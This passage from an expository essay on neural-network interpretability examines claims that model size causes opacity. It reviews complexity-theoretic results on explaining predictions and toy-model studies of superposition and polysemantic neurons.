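People who have a network's weights therefore don't need its training history to judge how opaque its inferences are. Training may still affect that opacity, because it determines the weights, and one procedure might regularly produce networks with more opaque inferences than another.

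Even a network with two parameters has training opacity, in Søgaard's view, because thousands or millions of examples may have affected each parameter in an order that nobody recorded. A perceptron with two weights shows how order can matter. It starts with both weights at zero and assigns an input to class 1 if the weighted sum is positive. After each mistake, which includes any sum of exactly zero, it adds the input values to the weights if the right answer was class 1 and subtracts them if it was class 0.

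Suppose a perceptron is trained on two examples, A = (1, 0) in class 1 and B = (−1, 1) in class 0. If A comes first, the weights become (1, 0), which also classify B correctly, so training stops. If B comes first, the weights become (1, −1), which also classify A correctly. Both perceptrons fit the training data perfectly, but for a new input (1, 2) the weighted sum is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the order of the examples determines the predicted class.

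In this small case, however, anyone who knows the order can see how the model reached its final state. Søgaard himself says that what led a network to its final state is inaccessible only without the training history. A missing record is a kind of restricted access, and engineers can avoid it by saving the seed and the data. With a complete record, the remaining obstacle is the number of updates, which for a large network is far more than anyone could follow. Søgaard rules out nonlinearity as a source of opacity because a short chain of nonlinear steps is easy to trace. By that standard he should also rule out order-dependence, because a short training run is easy to trace.

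He makes an exception for procedures with a guaranteed result. ID5R, a method for building decision trees, takes in examples one at a time but builds the same tree whatever their order. The older methods ID4 and ID5 don't guarantee this. In another footnote he traces the training opacity of k-means to a source outside his five properties, its random starting point, which can change the result even if the method processes all the data at once. For networks, Stein and Raidl's work on learning opacity covers the course of training in more detail.

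### Combinations of properties

Søgaard recognises that someone might blame the combination of these properties rather than any one of them, and he gives two replies.

Not all deep networks have all five properties. Many have no nonlinear activation functions, and others use parameters with only two possible values. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are other kinds of model. He lists five of these other kinds, including online random forests, which update their decision trees as new examples arrive. He says that researchers usually consider some of the five transparent.

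This reply is hard to reconcile with his verdict on size. If a large online random forest is transparent, size is not sufficient for inference opacity. If only small ones are transparent, instrumentality and incrementality together are not sufficient, but combinations that include size remain untested. His networks without nonlinear activation functions also pose a problem. A linear network with ten inputs, one output and a billion parameters computes only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A computer can calculate the ten weights and the constant exactly, and people can then read them.

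The other reply is that Søgaard knows of no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, however it was trained and however many of its variables lack a meaning. He proposes "a bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. If it is true, no combination of the other properties makes a small model opaque, so size is necessary for opacity as well as sufficient. He accepts that he has not proved size to be the only sufficient source, which would require examining every other possible source.

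Even if the hypothesis is true, the other properties could contribute to the opacity of large models. Apart from his brief remarks on combinations, Søgaard adds continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality only to small models, so he never tests whether they contribute to opacity in large ones. This matters for his practical advice that making networks discrete or linear will not be enough for transparency, and that research should concentrate on summarising them with fewer parameters. A network with a billion two-valued parameters may well remain opaque, but we can infer that from its size, not from the finding that continuity is harmless in a small classifier. And linearity is enough to make the linear network with ten inputs transparent.

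### Whether any small model is opaque

Some of the best evidence against Søgaard's hypothesis comes from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

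That network reads ten numbers one at a time, using 16 neurons, and gives the right position 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One stores approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number has raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one recent number. Leaving a number out is useful because the maximum falls only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers used this principle to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and the researchers could not match most of the neurons in the trained network to those in their own version.

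Under ARC's demanding standard of understanding, an explanation must let a reader deduce an estimate of a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. The researchers measure, in bits, how much surprising information about the weights the explanation relies on, then add any surprise remaining in the actual accuracy. They claim full understanding only if the total is no more than the number of bits needed to select the network in training. Their explanation of a 10-parameter network comes to about 40 bits, which they consider a plausible match.

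Søgaard's standard is much lower, and ARC's researchers arguably meet it in part for the 432-parameter network. But even as experts with full access to the network, they could not explain 11 of its 16 neurons. A Naive Bayes classifier with 215 yes-or-no inputs has about as many parameters, and anyone could look up what each one means. The two models differ in many ways besides nonlinearity, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause of opacity, but it makes it hard to believe that only the number of parameters matters.

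A defender of the hypothesis could say that 432 parameters are too many to count as small, since Søgaard gives no threshold. They could also measure size by the number of calculations, since the network reuses most of its weights for each of the ten numbers. Søgaard himself uses two counts. His verdict concerns the number of parameters, but his formula for simplifying a network penalizes each nonzero parameter, as well as any departure from the original network. The two counts can rank models differently, and larger sparse models can be easier to read. If every opaque model is large in some sense of the word, no observation could count against the hypothesis, so researchers would need to fix a unit and a threshold before testing it.

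### Complexity, method and what a network has learned

In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke compare two kinds of system that are far too large for one person to survey. Physicists at ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, use simulations that can involve about a million lines of code. Boge and Grünke still consider these simulations fairly transparent, because physicists wrote each part to represent some physical process, the 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, and regular tests check the parts separately and together. Any remaining opacity is due to complexity.

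Deep networks are complex too. One that physicists have used to look for signs of new particles has five hidden layers of 300 neurons, which allows about 2.4 trillion routes through them. But Boge and Grünke write that "complexity alone does not seem to be the culprit". An algorithm adjusts the weights thousands of times without a scientist's involvement, and nobody can reconstruct those steps from the finished network. Boge and Grünke call the resulting opacity induced by the method. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with unlimited powers of calculation, would not face it, because the demon could repeat the whole training run from the initial weights and the data.

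Their account of training largely agrees with Søgaard's, but the simulations pose a problem for his claim about size. If a million lines of code can be fairly transparent because people wrote every part for a known purpose, then size is not sufficient for opacity, and the meanings people give to parts may matter much more in large systems than in small ones. Søgaard could reply that the code is transparent only to a team that divides up the work. The comparison is also poorly controlled, since simulations and networks differ in much more than the origin of their parts.

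Boge and Grünke separate how a network learns from what it learns. They describe an experiment on what networks learn, in which Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognise simulated traces of a hypothetical particle, then removed the information about one physical quantity at a time from the data. For one version of the particle, the deep network did no better than chance once the information about the particle's mass was removed. For another version, it still did better than chance until the researchers also removed information about the angles at which the decay products emerged. The researchers knew which quantities to try because they had designed the particle. With an unexpected discovery, physicists might have no such list, and even a complete list would not give them a theory of what produced the data. Boge and Grünke call the lack of such a theory model-opacity and suspect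 that even the demon might not be able to overcome it, though it is arguably ignorance about particles rather than about the network.

Boge later argued that opacity about what was learned can't be reduced to opacity about how, and that it is unique to deep networks. Søgaard replies that researchers commonly attribute inference opacity to other kinds of model as well, so Boge must mean something slightly different. The particle experiment also casts doubt on the uniqueness claim. Chang and colleagues ran the test on a linear network with no hidden layer. For the second version of the particle, this network also kept some of its ability when they removed the mass information and lost it when they removed the angles. They needed the experiment to find out what the network relied on, even though it was not deep.

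## Proofs about how hard different models are to explain

Søgaard judged for himself whether each modified model was opaque. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, offers a measure that doesn't depend on personal judgment. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) choose a question about a single prediction and study how the time needed to answer it grows with the size of the model. If the question belongs to a harder class of problems for networks than for decision trees, they call trees more interpretable for that question.

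### Three queries about one prediction

In their setting, every input and output is 0 or 1. As an illustration, they imagine a journal that lets a computer reject papers, and an author who demands an explanation. The author could ask three things:

- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip the output? The answer might be to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
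- What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever values the others take? Perhaps the journal rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- If some inputs keep their values, what share of the completions (the ways of filling in the rest) leaves the output unchanged? Perhaps the journal rejects 19 out of 20 papers that never cite it.

Suppose a linear classifier has four binary inputs with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 5. When all the inputs are 1, the sum is 10 and the output is 1. The first input is enough to guarantee this output, because it contributes 5 even if the other three are 0. Changing it to 0 doesn't flip the output, since the other three also add up to 5. Flipping the output therefore requires changing at least two inputs, such as the first and second, which leaves a sum of 2.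 If the second input is fixed at 1 and the others can vary, five of their eight possible combinations still give 1. These are the four in which the first input is 1, and the one in which the first is 0 and the third and fourth are both 1.

### Polynomial time, NP-hard problems and counting

With four inputs, anyone can check every case. Complexity theory studies how the work grows as the number of inputs increases. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². For 60 binary inputs, n² is 3,600, but there are 2⁶⁰ cases to check, which is more than a billion billion. A computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 36 years, and each extra input would double the time.

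A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer when given evidence for it. For example, "Can changing at most five inputs flip this network's output?" is in NP because running the network on the changed inputs shows whether the output flips. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Theorists generally believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*). The hardness results below depend on that belief or on similar ones.

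Some problems seem to be even harder. Confirming that a set of inputs settles a network's output means showing that no values of the remaining inputs would change it, and there may be no short proof of this. Finding the smallest such set requires a search as well as this check, and the corresponding class is called Σ₂ᵖ. Counting how many solutions a problem has is at least as hard as determining whether it has one, and the counting counterpart to NP is called #P.

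### Why sorting works for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, a computer can find the smallest settling set by sorting the inputs. It first calculates how much each input's current value moves the sum towards the current output, compared with the opposite value. In the example, these amounts are 5, 3, 1 and 1. The computer then adds inputs to the set, starting with the largest amount, until the remaining inputs can't change the output.

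This works because the other inputs don't affect how much one free input can lower the sum. The possible losses add up, so it is always best to keep the inputs that could lower the sum most. The same list gives the smallest change, since flipping the inputs at the top moves the sum fastest. Sorting a million inputs takes roughly 20 million comparisons, which a computer finishes in seconds. Size alone, which Søgaard considers sufficient for inference opacity, therefore doesn't make either query hard.

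A network with a hidden layer has no single weight for each input. Consider a network with five inputs and three hidden neurons that computes

score = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2)

and outputs 1 if the score is at least 1. This happens when the first two inputs are equal or the last three are all 1. Suppose all five inputs are 1. One could try to rank them by the share of completions that preserve the output when only that input keeps its value. The share is 10 out of 16 for each of the last three inputs and 9 out of 16 for each of the first two. Sorting would therefore pick two of the last three, which don't settle the output, whereas the first two do. The first input looks useless alone because its effect depends entirely on the second. In a large network such dependencies can involve many inputs, and no general shortcut is known.

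### Trees, linear classifiers and networks

Barceló and colleagues worked out the complexity of these queries for linear classifiers, multilayer ReLU networks, and a type of decision diagram that generalises decision trees. Branches in these diagrams can merge, as long as no path contains the same test twice. A problem is "complete" for a complexity class if it belongs to that class and is as hard as anything in it. The class coNP is like NP, except that a "no" answer, rather than a "yes", is easy to verify.

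| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that settles the output | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set settles the output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with output 1 | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

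Networks are hardest or tied for hardest in every row, which agrees with their reputation. Whether trees or linear classifiers are easier depends on the query. Linear classifiers are easier for finding the smallest settling set, which is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, while trees are easier for counting completions.

Counting is easy in a tree because each input ends up at exactly one endpoint, so a computer can start from the endpoints and add up the completions branch by branch. The tests along a path also determine the output, but a smaller set may be enough. If a tree tests x₁ and then x₂, and x₂ = 1 leads to acceptance whatever the value of x₁, then x₂ = 1 alone determines the output. In a large tree, whether a test can be dropped can depend on many distant branches at once.

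Counting is hard for linear classifiers because many combinations of weights can add up to just above or just below the threshold. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a table of how many combinations produce each total. With weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the table needs only 11 entries, for totals from 0 to 10. With 100 weights of 30 digits each, the table could have more entries than there are combinations of inputs.

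The disadvantage of linear classifiers is therefore rather artificial. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for a linear classifier to within any chosen percentage, but that no fast algorithm can do so for multilayer networks in general. Someone who wants to know how likely a loan refusal was would probably accept an answer of about 62%. The disadvantage of trees is similarly limited, because a computer can quickly find a settling set from which no input can be dropped, though a smaller set may exist. In the linear example, the second, third and fourth inputs form such a set, even though the first input is enough on its own. The gap between networks and the two simpler classes thus seems more meaningful than either ordering of trees and linear classifiers.

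### Depth

The table doesn't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs already work for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues looked for a difference using parameterized complexity, which classifies problems by whether they become manageable when one quantity k stays small. Some NP-hard problems on a graph with n nodes take about 2ᵏ × n steps, or about a million for k = 10 and n = 1,000. For others, the obvious methods take about nᵏ steps, or 10³⁰ for the same k and n.

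Barceló and colleagues place the smallest-change query, in which up to k inputs may change, in a series of increasingly difficult classes defined by logic circuits of increasing depth. The query is no higher than level 10 for six-layer networks and at least as hard as level 11 for 36-layer networks. Six-layer networks are therefore easier to explain in this sense than 36-layer networks, provided that the levels are distinct, which nobody has proved. The result also requires weights with few digits, and it doesn't rank a six-layer network against a seven-layer one.

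This is some evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain, but shallow networks can be hard to explain too. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that finding the smallest settling set is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

### The number and size of models in an ensemble

An ensemble combines the votes of several models, as a random forest does with decision trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) in effect run two removal tests. They cap either the number of component models or the size of each one, let the other grow without limit, and check whether the ensemble is still hard to explain. They use the four queries in the table and a fifth, the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Each input's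 share is the effect of adding it, averaged over all possible sets of the other inputs.

| | Any number of small models | A few models of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Hard for all five queries | Polynomial time for four of the five |
| Linear classifiers | Hard for all five queries | Hard for all five queries |

Limiting the size of the component models doesn't help with either type. A small model can express a simple condition on a few inputs, and enough of these conditions together can encode a very hard problem. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the models, not from the size of each one.

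Limiting the number of models helps only when the models are trees. An input reaches one endpoint in each tree, so k trees with m endpoints each allow at most mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 1,000 endpoints each allow up to a billion combinations, which a computer can go through. Three hundred trees with ten endpoints each have the same total number of endpoints but allow up to 10³⁰⁰ combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer, deeper trees. Limiting the number of trees doesn't help with one of the five queries, finding the smallest settling set, because it is already hard for one tree.

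In an ensemble of linear classifiers, two are enough to make the smallest change hard to find, and five make finding the smallest settling set Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For example, suppose that one classifier votes yes if a weighted sum is at least 100, the other votes yes if the same sum is at most 100, and the ensemble requires both votes. The ensemble then outputs yes only if the sum is exactly 100. Deciding whether any input does this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues base their proof on it. Subset-sum is hard only when the weights have many digits, because a running table of totals would solve it for small whole numbers. An ensemble of two linear classifiers with rounded weights may therefore be manageable.

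These results make it difficult to treat "size" as a single candidate cause. Two forests with the same number of leaves can differ greatly in how hard they are to explain, and a pair of linear classifiers can be harder to explain than a single one with far more inputs. For neural networks, having one model or several hardly matters, because a computer can quickly rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network.

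### Interactions between inputs

Comparing a linear classifier with a network changes several things at once, including the hidden layers, the nonlinearity and the ways in which inputs can affect one another. Additive networks allow a closer comparison. They pass each input through its own small network and add up the results:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each f can be deep and strongly nonlinear, but no input changes the effect of another. For such models, an existing algorithm finds the smallest settling set by calling a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output. The number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks, when some of the small networks take several inputs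 together. This holds even if no small network takes more than a certain fixed number of inputs, but the theorem doesn't establish that it holds when that number is two.

The problem also becomes easier when the interactions are sparse. Suppose one small network takes inputs 1 and 2, another takes 2 and 3, and a third takes 4 and 5. The inputs then split into two independent groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. If every group is small, a computer can calculate how much each group could reduce the score and then find the best overall set of inputs, again with a number of verifier calls proportional to the size of the model.

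Refaeli and colleagues trained models on nine datasets, first with a small network for every pair of inputs and then with sparse interactions. Among other methods, they ran a simple search on each model that starts with all the inputs and drops one whenever the verifier confirms that the output is still guaranteed. In the linear example, this search would end with three inputs if it started by dropping the first input. The guarantees covered only small changes to the inputs, not every possible value.

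The simple search took less time on the sparse models for all nine datasets. On COMPAS, the data about reoffending, the average time fell from 2,805 to 1,334 seconds, and the average set shrank from 50% to 32% of the inputs. Sets were smaller on seven of the nine datasets, and the sparse models' accuracy was never more than about one percentage point lower. Because the search method and data were the same and accuracy barely changed, this is fairly good evidence that interactions make models harder to explain in this sense. But removing interactions also removes parameters, since a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and the sparse version omits the small networks for most of them. Several averages for the full models are also just below 3,600 seconds, so some searches probably reached a one-hour limit before they could drop every unnecessary input.

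The new method, which uses the groups, averaged 40 seconds on the sparse COMPAS models and found sets containing about 20% of the inputs. On a bike-rental dataset, it solved every case when two or three inputs could interact directly but had much more trouble when four could. Model accuracy rose slightly, from 91.6% with two interacting inputs to 93.0% with four.

### Finding circuits

Adolfi and colleagues ask similar questions about the neurons inside a multilayer network instead of its inputs. One question is whether a circuit of at most a given number of neurons produces the same output as the whole network when every other neuron is set to zero. Deciding this is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs. The problem stays hard when the network has few layers, few inputs and small weights, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit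 close to the smallest size.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify a weaker goal that a computer can reach quickly, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. The computer removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then puts the last one back. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one neuron it needs, but any of the others may be unnecessary. A widely used tool for finding circuits automatically also removes components one by one. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why its circuits can be useful yet contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

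This affects the use of circuit size as a measure of interpretability. Gao and colleagues define a circuit differently from these proofs, but they also had no guarantee that their algorithm had found the smallest circuits. If small circuits are easier to find in sparse models, the search could account for part of the difference between their sparse and dense models, but it is unlikely to account for all of a gap as large as the sixteenfold one they found.

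### Explanations of overall behaviour

Neural networks look much easier to explain if the question is about their average behaviour. One can look for a set of inputs that usually determines the output across a whole dataset, rather than the inputs that settle one prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that such a set can be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The set may not be the smallest possible, but dropping any input from it would make it less reliable than required. The corresponding problem for one prediction is NP-hard for neural networks, and even for decision trees if the inputs are independent.

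The linear classifier with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1 shows why the two problems differ. When the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the output is 1. If no input is fixed, 9 of the 16 possible combinations (56%) give the same output. Fixing the second input at 0 lowers the share to 4 of 8 (50%). Because fixing an input can make the output less certain, a search that drops inputs one at a time can stop too early. Averaged over all 16 cases, however, fixing the second input raises the chance of getting the same output from 50.8% to 51.6%. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another input never lowers this average, for any model.

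*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives a stronger result for models with independent inputs that each take a limited number of values. Its algorithm only needs to run the model on input values of its choice. With high probability, it finds a set of at most k inputs that is nearly as reliable as the best set of that size. The running time grows steeply with k but only polynomially with the total number of inputs. The guarantee is the same for a small tree and a deep network, because depth and the number of parameters affect the difficulty of finding such a set only through the time it takes to run the model.

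### Typical models, approximate answers and human readers

An NP-hardness proof shows that a class of models contains hard cases, but it does not show that most models in the class are hard to explain. For instance, every linear classifier can be written as a multilayer network, which is no harder to explain than the classifier if one knows where it came from. Trained networks might have regular structure that makes queries easy, and solvers for NP-complete problems often work well on large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far, such as inconsistent results from circuit-finding tools, counts against such structure, but poor tools might also explain those results.

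Finding a small explanation can be hard even if it doesn't have to be the smallest. Koriche and Bounia summarise proofs of this for sets of inputs that make one prediction sufficiently likely. For both networks and decision trees, it is NP-hard to find such a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. The set of all inputs is useless as an explanation but is always within a factor of d of the smallest, so no fast method can be relied on to do much better in the worst case. These proofs rule out a size guarantee that holds for every model, but a fast method may still give short explanations for most of the predictions people ask about.

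The link to human understanding is weaker still, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. For example, a network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, so a computer can answer all three queries about a prediction by trying every combination, even if nobody can say what any of the network's neurons does. The answers depend only on the function that the model computes, so they are identical for two networks that compute the same function, even if each neuron has a clear meaning in one network and several unrelated meanings in the other.

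## Small networks built to show when concepts share neurons

Checking what a neuron represents in an ordinary trained network is hard because nobody has a list of the concepts the network contains. A neuron that responds to dogs and cars might store two concepts, or one concept for which people have no word. Researchers avoid this problem by training tiny networks on invented data whose features they choose, so they know the right interpretation in advance. They can also change one property of the data or the network at a time and train as many copies as they need.

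### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives an early example of a neuron in an image network that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies.

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The activity of a two-neuron layer can be drawn as a point on a plane, with one neuron on each axis. Each feature is assumed to have its own direction on the plane, and the point moves further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. If the directions lie along the axes, each neuron has one meaning. But a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Measuring activity along one direction then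 also picks up some of the overlapping feature, which researchers call interference. Large layers can store many extra features with only slight overlap, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again.

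A sparse autoencoder is a tool designed to undo superposition. It is a second, usually much wider network that researchers train on the activity of one layer of the network they are studying. It learns to rebuild that activity for each input by adding up a few directions from a long list, which is also learned in training. If the layer stores features as overlapping directions, and few features are present at once, the learned directions should match the features. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, toy models of superposition prompted much of the work on such tools. However, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that a sparse autoencoder can itself mix features that often occur together.

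### Rare features and a nonlinearity

This line of experiments started with Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features into a smaller number of hidden neurons and then reproduce the list. The network computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is the list of feature values, W is the table of weights that turns x into hidden values, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were and how heavily errors on each one counted in the loss (its importance). They also applied the method of difference by training a linear version of the network that was identical except that it lacked the final ReLU.

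In one experiment, the network had five features and two hidden neurons. When the features were common, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The linear version never stores more features than it has hidden neurons, however rare the features are. The number of features stored in two hidden neurons is therefore:

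| | Common features | Features absent 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| With ReLU | 2 | 5 |

The ReLU and the rarity of the features interact. Neither makes any difference alone, but together they let the network represent three extra features. Tests that add one factor at a time would therefore detect neither cause, while tests that remove one at a time would detect both.

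### Two features in one neuron

The smallest case shows why both are necessary. Suppose two features are each either present (1) or absent (0), and a single hidden neuron stores them with weights 1 and −1. The neuron has no activation function, so its value is h = x₁ − x₂, which can be negative. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the output is (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and the output is (0, 1). Both outputs are correct. If both features are present, they cancel out, so h is 0 and the output is (0, 0), which is wrong for both. Without the ReLU, the output is wrong even when only one feature is present. For example, an input of (1, 0) gives (1, −1), as if there were a negative amount of the second feature.

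If each feature is present independently with probability p, both are present with probability p². The ReLU network makes two errors in that case and none otherwise, so its expected squared error is 2p². The expected squared error is p for a network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, and 2p for one that shares the neuron without a ReLU.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
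|---|---|---|---|
| Store one feature, drop the other | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share the neuron without ReLU | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Share the neuron with ReLU | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

With the ReLU, sharing is better than dropping a feature whenever p is below one half, and its advantage grows as the features become rarer. Without the ReLU, sharing always produces twice the error of dropping a feature. A linear network could reduce its errors by rescaling the outputs and adding constants, but Shi and colleagues calculate that even the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. This gives the same total error as storing one feature and always guessing the average for the other.

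The same method works for three features in two hidden neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, the values before the ReLU are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros. When two are present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no readout could distinguish this input from one with no features.

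Elhage and colleagues tested the two-feature case by varying how rare both features were and making the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks either did not represent the second feature, stored it in superposition or used the neuron for it alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and largely matched the calculated ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved limits on the error of such networks in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. These limits support some of the findings and are most precise when features are very rare.

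### When neurons become polysemantic

These networks show superposition but reveal little about individual neurons. The hidden neurons have no activation function, so rotating all the feature directions together does not change the network's behavior, and which features line up with which neuron is therefore arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues addressed this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer as well and training networks with ten features and five hidden neurons.

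When features were present at least half the time, each neuron stored a single feature. When they were present 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic and stored eight features between them. At 4% or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. The results therefore indicate the best arrangement, which a single training run might not find, although typical runs often ended up with something similar.

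Adding neurons doesn't necessarily reduce the sharing. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used the original network with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were present at a time. Narrow networks stored only some of the features, and wider ones stored more until they stored them all. The number of stored features per hidden neuron rose with width until roughly that point, then fell. The width needed to store every feature grows roughly in proportion to the number present at once. Widening a layer to make its neurons clearer might therefore make it store more features and leave its neurons just as mixed.

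### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023) that neurons can become polysemantic by chance, because of the random starting weights, even if there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They present this as an additional cause, compatible with superposition.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains the mechanism. The network is similar to the one with a single ReLU, but it has no biases, and the loss includes a penalty on the total activity of the hidden neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. If a step of training adds 10% to each weight and the penalty subtracts 0.02, a weight of 0.3 grows to 0.31, but a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09. Over many steps, each feature loses all its weights except the largest,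 so the neuron that happened to start with the strongest connection to the feature ends up representing it.

At the start of training, two features may both connect most strongly to the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training moves at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and the neuron ends up storing both features, as in the worked example above.

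With m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same one, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. With 256 features there are 32,640 pairs, so a network with 256 neurons should have about 64 shared neurons, and one with 4,096 should have about four. Experiments over this range of widths agreed well with the formula. The expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,000 neurons.

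The training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. One commenter on the preliminary report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested how the amount of sharing changes with how often features occur together. They also noted that the kind of activity penalty they used is uncommon in practice.

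The two accounts suggest different remedies. If neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them, the network needs more neurons or fewer features. If the starting weights are the cause, a change to the training procedure could be enough. For example, one could split a shared neuron into two slightly different copies and continue training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides some evidence that the starting point matters. In it, giving neurons a negative bias at the start of training increased the number that ended up with one meaning.

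### Changing superposition without changing the data

Networks trained on rare features differ from those trained on common ones in what they have to learn as well as in how much superposition they use. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied superposition while keeping the data and the width fixed. It did this by changing weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Strong weight decay produced networks that stored roughly as many features as they had hidden neurons. Reversing it, so that training pushed the weights of each feature towards a standard overall size, produced networks that stored nearly all the features as overlapping directions.

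At the same width, the networks with more superposition had lower loss. Their loss was also roughly inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m. In networks with little superposition, the loss came mainly from features that the network had ignored, so it depended on how common those features were. These results concern accuracy rather than interpretability, but they suggest that forcing a network to give each feature its own neuron would make it less accurate unless it also became wider.

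Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width was proportional to width raised to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined only the final layer of weights, which turns the model's internal activity into next-token predictions. Such models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the features must overlap in that layer. The match with the toy model is suggestive, but another mechanism could produce a similar exponent, and the result is little evidence about whether neurons in the middle of the network are polysemantic.

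### Features that occur together

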